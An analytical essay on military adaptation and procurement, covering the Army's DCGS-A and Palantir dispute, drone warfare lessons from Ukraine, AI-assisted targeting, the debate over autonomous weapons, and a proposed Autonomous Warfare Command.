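The Army's intelligence analysts had more reports on bombings, informants, phone numbers and tribal leaders than they could use, and the reports were scattered across many databases. The Distributed Common Ground System-Army, or DCGS-A, was supposed to bring them together. The Army awarded the first contract in 2001, and large defense companies such as Raytheon, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman built the system. It became a program of record, meaning it had its own approved requirement and budget line. Palantir, a Silicon Valley company founded in 2004 with some CIA-backed money, sold a finished product for the same purpose.

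The New Republic's *Boondoggle Goes Boom* describes how the two compared in Kandahar in November 2011, after bombs killed four soldiers from one brigade within a week. Analysts had spent a day and a half trying to make a map with DCGS-A. In three hours, a Palantir representative showed them which way insurgents were moving through the district and pointed out four failed attacks with the same kind of bomb, which the analysts had not connected. The 82nd Airborne Division, which oversaw the area, asked for the software, which cost $2.5 million. The Army refused and sent more DCGS-A equipment and staff. The division got Palantir only after Duncan Hunter, a congressman and former Marine, appealed to the Army's chief of staff.

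*Trump, Palantir, and the Battle to Clean Up a Huge Army Procurement Swamp* (Brill, 2017) counts 28 such urgent requests over four years. The Army's own testers said DCGS-A was unreliable. In April 2012 they drafted a report in which 96 percent of Palantir's users called it effective and easy to use. Army officials ordered the copies destroyed and issued a version without the praise.

Lieutenant General Mary Legere, the Army's top intelligence officer, defended DCGS-A, arguing that it alone could reach every layer of intelligence and that a missing piece of data might be the one that mattered. She objected that Palantir's software was proprietary, that it did not connect properly with Army sources, and that its data arrived late. The New Republic accepted the last point as fair. The concern about proprietary software was also reasonable, since an army that depends on one company's product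 may find it hard to switch. But an analyst in Kandahar said that DCGS-A lacked a database his team needed, and in 2012 the Army's evaluators found the system "not operationally effective."

Katharina McFarland, who was in charge of the purchase, told Brill that Palantir "had salesmen in the field who pushed a few people." Brill agrees that salesmen often prompted the requests. Palantir also had lobbyists, who passed soldiers' complaints on to Congress, and it stood to win a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of the public story comes from Palantir, its customers and its lawsuit, and Brill discloses that he is a friend of Palantir's lawyer, David Boies. Still, the sales effort cannot explain the Army's own test results.

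Barno and Bensahel write of "overwhelming evidence" that Palantir would work better and save more soldiers' lives. The evidence that analysts found Palantir easier to use is very strong. The claim that it would save more lives is plausible but rests on users' testimony, and nobody seems to have tested it as Rohlfs and Sullivan tested the MRAP.

### In court, and afterward

In December 2015 the Army invited bids to develop a new version of DCGS-A, on terms that effectively excluded companies selling finished software. Palantir protested to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, but the office ruled for the Army. Palantir then sued, citing a 1994 law that tells agencies to consider commercial products first. In the fall of 2016 Judge Marian Blank Horn found the Army's conduct "arbitrary and capricious" and stopped the bidding, though she declined to find bad faith.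 The Federal Circuit, an appeals court, upheld her order in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018). The courts ruled that the Army had failed to look properly at what it could buy, but did not decide whose software was better.

In March 2019 the Army chose Palantir over Raytheon to supply a new version of the system, so it had changed course before Barno and Bensahel's book came out. It has since come to rely heavily on Palantir. In 2025 the Army merged 75 contracts into one 10-year agreement worth up to $10 billion, though it has not committed to spending that much, according to Washington Technology's *Palantir signs $10B enterprise agreement with Army* (2025). The Army's chief information officer said in Nextgov's *The Army's giant data deal with Palantir is a harbinger* (2025) that the agreement would be one of many such deals.

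Palantir's work for the Army now goes well beyond intelligence databases. The company received $127 million of a $192 million award to lead production of TITAN, a truck-mounted station that uses AI to turn sensor data into proposed targets (Lawrence, 2026, *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*). In September 2026 the Army gave it another $48.1 million to modernize how it manages ammunition (Terrill, 2026, *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*).

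A month earlier the Pentagon had issued a memo directing up to $244 million in work to Palantir without competitive bids. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, notes that the memo ordered agencies to find uses for the company's software but omitted the justifications required for skipping competition. Palantir won in court by arguing that the Army should look at everything on the market. It now has the advantages of an incumbent, and a newcomer with a better product could face the kind of resistance Palantir once did.

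### Who buys, and who fights

Barno and Bensahel blame a tension in the Pentagon's structure. The services concentrate on future wars. The combatant commands, such as US Central Command in the Middle East, fight the present ones but depend on the services for most of their equipment. The acquisition system that connects them is slow. Gates said it sought "a 99 percent solution over a period of years" when the wars needed a 75 percent solution within months.

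This diagnosis explains the MRAP case well, because the services were protecting money for a future vehicle. It explains DCGS-A less well, since both it and Palantir were meant for the war in progress and the Army was defending a program it already had. James Mattis's experience supports the diagnosis, though. As head of Central Command, he got Palantir for the Marine units under him, but the Army kept refusing it to its own units. The services also have some reason to be concerned with the future. They planned to put most of the MRAPs into storage, and those vehicles would be of limited use in a war with China.

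Barno and Bensahel would give combatant commanders a larger role in making the services adapt. This would have helped Mattis, but it would not have guaranteed MRAPs in 2005, when the commanders in charge of Iraq expected to reduce their forces soon. They also propose a Defense Adaptation Board, a yearly rapid-adaptation competition and a "skunkworks" (a small team working outside the normal rules), and they want to strengthen existing rapid-adaptation organizations. Greenwald names the Strategic Capabilities Office, which finds new uses for existing weapons, and an "Asymmetric Working Group," presumably the Army's Asymmetric Warfare Group.

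Gansler and his colleagues counted over 20 ad hoc bodies already handling urgent requests in the Pentagon and the services, so adding more may not help. Many could take only smaller programs, and the MRAP program grew too large for them. It had to go through the ordinary system, with Gates removing obstacles. Gansler's group recommended one separate organization with its own money. That seems better, because a board or a skunkworks without a budget would still have to ask the services to pay.

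In October 2020, within weeks of the book's publication, the Army instead announced that it would close both the Asymmetric Warfare Group, which sent experienced soldiers to study enemy methods and advise units, and the Rapid Equipping Force, which bought urgently needed gear. Both shut down in 2021. The Army said that it was turning from counterinsurgency to large-scale combat and that other offices would continue the two groups' useful work. Barno and Bensahel had warned against this reasoning because it assumes that the Army knows what kind of war it will fight next.

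The Pentagon has done more about slow acquisition. In August 2025 it ordered an end to the joint process for approving requirements, and in November Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an overhaul that favors commercial products and faster delivery. These changes address Barno and Bensahel's complaint but do not adopt their remedies, and there is no sign of a Defense Adaptation Board.

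## Why the authors expect faster technology to reward adaptability

The Army closed its two rapid-adaptation groups because it was confident about what kind of war would come next. In Part III of the book and in several articles, Barno and Bensahel explain why they think such confidence is becoming more dangerous.

### The argument

A military has to plan for a particular war, but because its forecasts usually fail, Barno and Bensahel say it must also "prepare to be completely wrong." They give three reasons to expect forecasts to be even less accurate in future. The first is strategic uncertainty. China and Russia want to reshape their regional orders, Iran and North Korea are volatile, and climate change or urbanization could cause unrest almost anywhere. The second is that future wars will spread to outer space and cyberspace. Militaries have used both for decades to support forces on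 land, at sea and in the air, but nobody has fought a major war in either, so "history offers no guidance." The third is that technology is changing exponentially.

They also think the US is more exposed than its likely enemies. Most of those enemies can concentrate on one region and one opponent, while American planners have to consider all these enemies as well as terrorist and insurgent groups. The US also defends the existing international order, so a country that wants to overturn that order can choose when and where to attack, and might even plan its whole war around forcing the Americans to adapt.

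Barno and Bensahel conclude that improving the ability to adapt is "just as important as preparing to fight." In the book, they add that adapting will become harder as it becomes more important. If fast change makes adapting harder for everyone, extra effort may improve adaptability less, which complicates their argument. The effort would still be worthwhile if it helped an army adapt faster than its enemy.

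### Is the gap growing?

To show how fast technology is changing, Barno and Bensahel write that radio took 38 years to reach 50 million users, while Facebook took one year and the phone game Pokémon Go took 19 days. The Facebook figure seems to be wrong, since the site opened in 2004 and reached 50 million users in 2007. The bigger problem is that these numbers measure how fast consumers adopt products. A factory had to build every radio, whereas Pokémon Go was a free download for phones that people already owned. Most weapons also have to be manufactured, and an army has to train people to use them.

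The comparison works better for the software inside weapons. According to a Foreign Affairs essay by Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan, which the Ukrainian site Hvylya summarizes, Ukrainian drone units update their software every two weeks, while NATO takes 15 to 20 months to revise its doctrine. Software and doctrine differ, but the figures give at least a rough measure of how fast each organization changes.

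Barno and Bensahel's article has no such measure for the adaptation gap. Gates's remark that American forecasts have been wrong every time since Vietnam doesn't show that the gap is growing, because it doesn't cover how far off each forecast was, and nobody seems to have measured that. The gap is plausibly growing, but the case for adaptability doesn't depend on it, because a gap that had stayed the same size since Vietnam would be reason enough to prepare for surprises.

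Barno and Bensahel also forecast fairly well. In *War in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018), they predicted "the return of mass," meaning that cheap manufacturing would let many countries and groups field weapons in large numbers. They wanted the US to move from a few very expensive systems toward swarms of autonomous drones, and they cited the defense analyst T. X. Hammes, who thought such swarms might favor the defender. Much of this came true in Ukraine, although most of the drones there are not autonomous. But it is still hard to pick the right item from a list of promising technologies. The same article listed railguns, and the US Navy gave up on its railgun in 2021.

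The US Army had even better evidence about drones and did little with it. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, describes the case in a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026). In Iraq in 2006, a brigade paired drones with Apache helicopters, and its commander said this raised mission success from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. Ten years later, the general who led the Army's aviation center argued against buying many more drones because they would take away from manned aircraft.

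In between, the Army had put Apaches under one command with the Shadow, an aging drone that took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather that Apaches handled easily. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the pairing, which the Army kept until 2025. This supports Barno and Bensahel's account of how institutions resist change, but it weakens their premise about prediction, because the Army could have foreseen that drones would be important.

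### Machine speed and human decisions

In the 2018 article, Barno and Bensahel wrote that AI could speed up combat so much that keeping pace with an enemy might mean "taking humans out of the decision cycle." They called letting machines decide to kill people "fraught with moral peril," but thought it might become necessary to survive, let alone win. They expected enemies to race to use this technology, which would put a force that waits for human approval at a disadvantage.

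Barno and Bensahel did not repeat this in their 2020 article, which mentions AI and autonomous weapons only among the things that make the next war hard to predict. The abstract of the book's chapter on future war refers more generally to the scale and speed of change.

So far, people have stayed closer to the decision than the 2018 article suggested. Steckler reports that all the unmanned systems in Ukraine still need at least one human pilot, and that Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. AI helps these pilots. One Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300 a drone, and a 2025 study found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. But many units now counter jamming another way, by flying drones on long fiber-optic cables, which keeps the pilot in full control. Petraeus expects fully autonomous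 systems "within a couple of years," with humans still defining the missions, according to CBS News' *Ex-CIA director David Petraeus says U.S. needs to learn "whole new concept of warfare" from Ukraine*.

Targeting has sped up more. An American intelligence official said that image-recognition software had raised the number of targets the military could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude model had raised it to 5,000. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, so the software probably did not limit the number of strikes. Steckler does not think the faster strikes brought strategic success.

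Barno and Bensahel treated humans as either in the decision cycle or out of it, but an officer with a few seconds to approve each target is still in the cycle and may not be deciding much. The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not settle this, because it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining "appropriate." Steckler would allow full autonomy for some defensive tasks, such as intercepting a missile headed for a city, but wants people to weigh the risk to civilians. The argument that full autonomy is necessary is strong when a missile will land within seconds, but much weaker for choosing which people to attack, because a short delay there will rarely lose a war.

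### One F-35A or 15,000 drones

In June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, West Point's Modern War Institute re-released a 2021 interview with Barno and Bensahel, *Adapting During War* (2022), as a framework for understanding adaptation in that war. *Drones, the Air Littoral, and the Looming Irrelevance of the U.S. Air Force* (2024) applied the war's lessons to the United States. Barno and Bensahel argued that drones now dominated the air littoral, the airspace from the ground up to several thousand feet, below where most manned aircraft fly, and that the Air Force could no longer protect troops from air attack. In January 2024, a drone had killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan, which by their account ended almost 70 years of unbroken American air superiority over US troops.

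Barno and Bensahel criticized the Air Force for planning to buy 1,763 F-35A fighters and keep them until 2070. Hammes had estimated that one F-35A costs at least $460 million to buy and operate over its life, while a Chinese Sunflower attack drone costs about $30,000. They quoted his conclusion that one jet costs as much as 16,000 drones, though his figures give about 15,300. Hammes doubled his number to 32,000 because only about half of the jets are fully mission capable at any time.

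The comparison has larger problems than rounding. The jet's cost includes decades of operation, while the drone's is only its purchase price and leaves out crews, launchers and storage. Using only the jet's purchase price, about $130 million, lowers the ratio to about 4,300. The two weapons also do different jobs, since a Sunflower flies once and destroys itself, while an F-35A can fight other aircraft and come back. Barno and Bensahel concede that the jet "remains an important platform for high-intensity conventional warfare." Hammes's figures are useful for judging which purchase would give an enemy's air defenses more trouble, which was his question, but they do not show that the Air Force should buy drones instead of jets.

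The article praises the Army for reacting first, by canceling a reconnaissance helicopter it had spent $2 billion on and deciding to retire the Shadow. Given Steckler's account, retiring the Shadow looks less like quick adaptation.

### Copy the drones or counter them

Matthew Revels, an Army strategist, and Eric Uribe, an Army major, think the US is learning the wrong lesson from Ukraine. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, they argue that armies successfully adopt only the innovations that suit how they prefer to fight. Russia has always relied on artillery, and small drones make its artillery more accurate and extend its reach. The American army relies on airpower and fast-moving armored forces, which drones obstruct. Revels and Uribe want it to invest in air defenses against drones, electronic warfare and deception so that its tanks can move again. Units might go into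 battle with their radios off, acting on the commander's intent alone.

That last idea is close to Barno and Bensahel's proposal to train without digital networks, and both pairs of writers want much better defenses against drones. They disagree about whether the Army should change its way of fighting or protect it. Revels and Uribe are right that copying a stalemate would be a poor ambition for the US. But an army's preference for maneuver is not evidence that maneuver will work, and whether it does depends heavily on defenses that do not yet exist. In *Innovation and Adaptation*, a study for the Army War College, Bolton and Nagl (2026) cite the recent fighting with Iran and find that current defenses against drones appear insufficient. The disagreement supports Barno and Bensahel's premise about prediction, because American officers have watched the same war for four years and still cannot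 agree on what to expect in the next one.

### Adaptation without factories

Russia is a difficult case for the claim that the US is unusually exposed. When it invaded Ukraine in 2022, it had the advantages Barno and Bensahel attribute to an aggressor, since it was fighting in one region, against one enemy, at a time it chose. It still badly misjudged the war, and Bolton and Nagl list its mistaken assessment of Ukraine's capabilities among the main reasons it invaded. Choosing the war may have made Russian leaders more confident in their forecast without making it more accurate.

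Bolton and Nagl's evidence on adaptation mostly supports the book. They credit Ukraine with decentralized command and new AI tools at Bakhmut, and say that Russia's centralized command limited its use of similar tools. But the Russians copied Ukraine's drone innovations and sometimes outpaced them. Ruzic (2026) adds in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that the engineers who make Russia's Lancet attack drone respond to operators' complaints within weeks. A rigid army can evidently adapt quickly in some respects when it has to. And at Avdiivka in early 2024, Russia won by massing more troops and accepting more casualties.

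Ruzic also describes an American "adaptation gap," but he means that the US fields and improves weapons more slowly than its rivals do. Its programs typically take five to 10 years. He thinks other countries can borrow some of Ukraine's methods, such as having engineers work alongside combat units, but cannot reproduce the whole system without a comparable war.

Ukraine's adaptability also depends on production. The country made 4 million military drones in 2025 and plans to make 7 million in 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *How the United States is Learning from Drone Warfare in Ukraine* (2026). The US Marine Corps had 3,500 small attack drones in May 2026, up from none the previous October. The Pentagon wants to buy more than 200,000 by 2027 for $1 billion. Steckler estimates that Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, a rate that would use up the Pentagon's whole purchase in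 about three weeks.

More spending will not close this gap quickly. Chinese drones make up over 80 percent of the world's commercial market, and American manufacturers rely on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. The Pentagon started its Replicator program in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Barno and Bensahel doubted in 2024 that it would succeed, and by its August 2025 deadline it had delivered only hundreds of drones, most of them a model that costs about $100,000. Steckler blames bureaucracy as well as weak industry. The one clear success has been LUCAS, a $35,000 attack drone that a small company copied from an Iranian design. It was flying in combat less than a year after the company won its contract.

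Steckler concludes that what the US military can improvise under fire "will matter far less" than what it built, tested and trained with beforehand. This challenges the claim that adaptability is just as important as preparation. The MRAP program, which he cites as a harmful delay, shows why he may be right. Nine manufacturers could start building trucks once Gates removed the obstacles, but if a war with China cut off the supply of batteries, no defense secretary could restore it in a few months.

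But many of Steckler's recommendations would make the military more adaptable, including anonymous channels for reporting equipment that doesn't work and a greater willingness to drop failures. A stockpile of drones would also lose value quickly if nobody could update it. Adaptability cannot replace factories, and Barno and Bensahel do not claim that it can. But two of their remedies for technology, a skunkworks and an annual competition, are better suited to finding a solution than to mass-producing it.

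### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In a September 2026 speech at the House of Lords, quoted by UK Defence Journal, Petraeus called the changes he helped make in 2006 "modest compared with what is required now." He said the main American problem was transforming military institutions fast enough to exploit new technology, rather than inventing it. Military Times' *US military needs 'urgent revolutionary institutional change' to prepare for modern war* (2026) reports that he made the same argument in October. He and Flanagan have also warned that the $54.6 billion the Pentagon wants for autonomous warfare could be wasted. In a passage quoted by Small Wars Journal, they wrote that a drone is only "an asset on a spreadsheet" without doctrine, trained units and educated leaders.

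This fits Barno and Bensahel's view that technology, doctrine and leadership all have to change. But Petraeus wants the military to start with "an entirely new concept of warfare" and then reconsider every major institution in light of it. Such a concept is a forecast, and if Barno and Bensahel are right to distrust forecasts, rebuilding the whole military around what worked in Ukraine could again prepare it for the wrong war.

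On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters to speed up the use of drones and robots across the services. He said the war in Ukraine showed the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command does not exist yet, but its planning team intends to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027, and have an initial capability by October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress would have to authorize it, and the start-up money is supposed to come from a budget bill that may not pass (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*).

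On paper, the plan addresses the split between the services that buy equipment and the commands that fight, because the new command would have its own "service-like authorities." *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the planners also want to judge the command by how fast a battlefield problem gets a working solution, which is close to what Barno and Bensahel would want to measure.

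The danger is that a command built around one family of weapons will have a reason to defend them, as the Army defended DCGS-A. Barno and Bensahel warned in 2018 of an "unknown x-factor," a secret technology that first appears in the next major war and could make existing weapons obsolete. If such a technology made drones obsolete, the officers best placed to notice might have careers that depended on drones.
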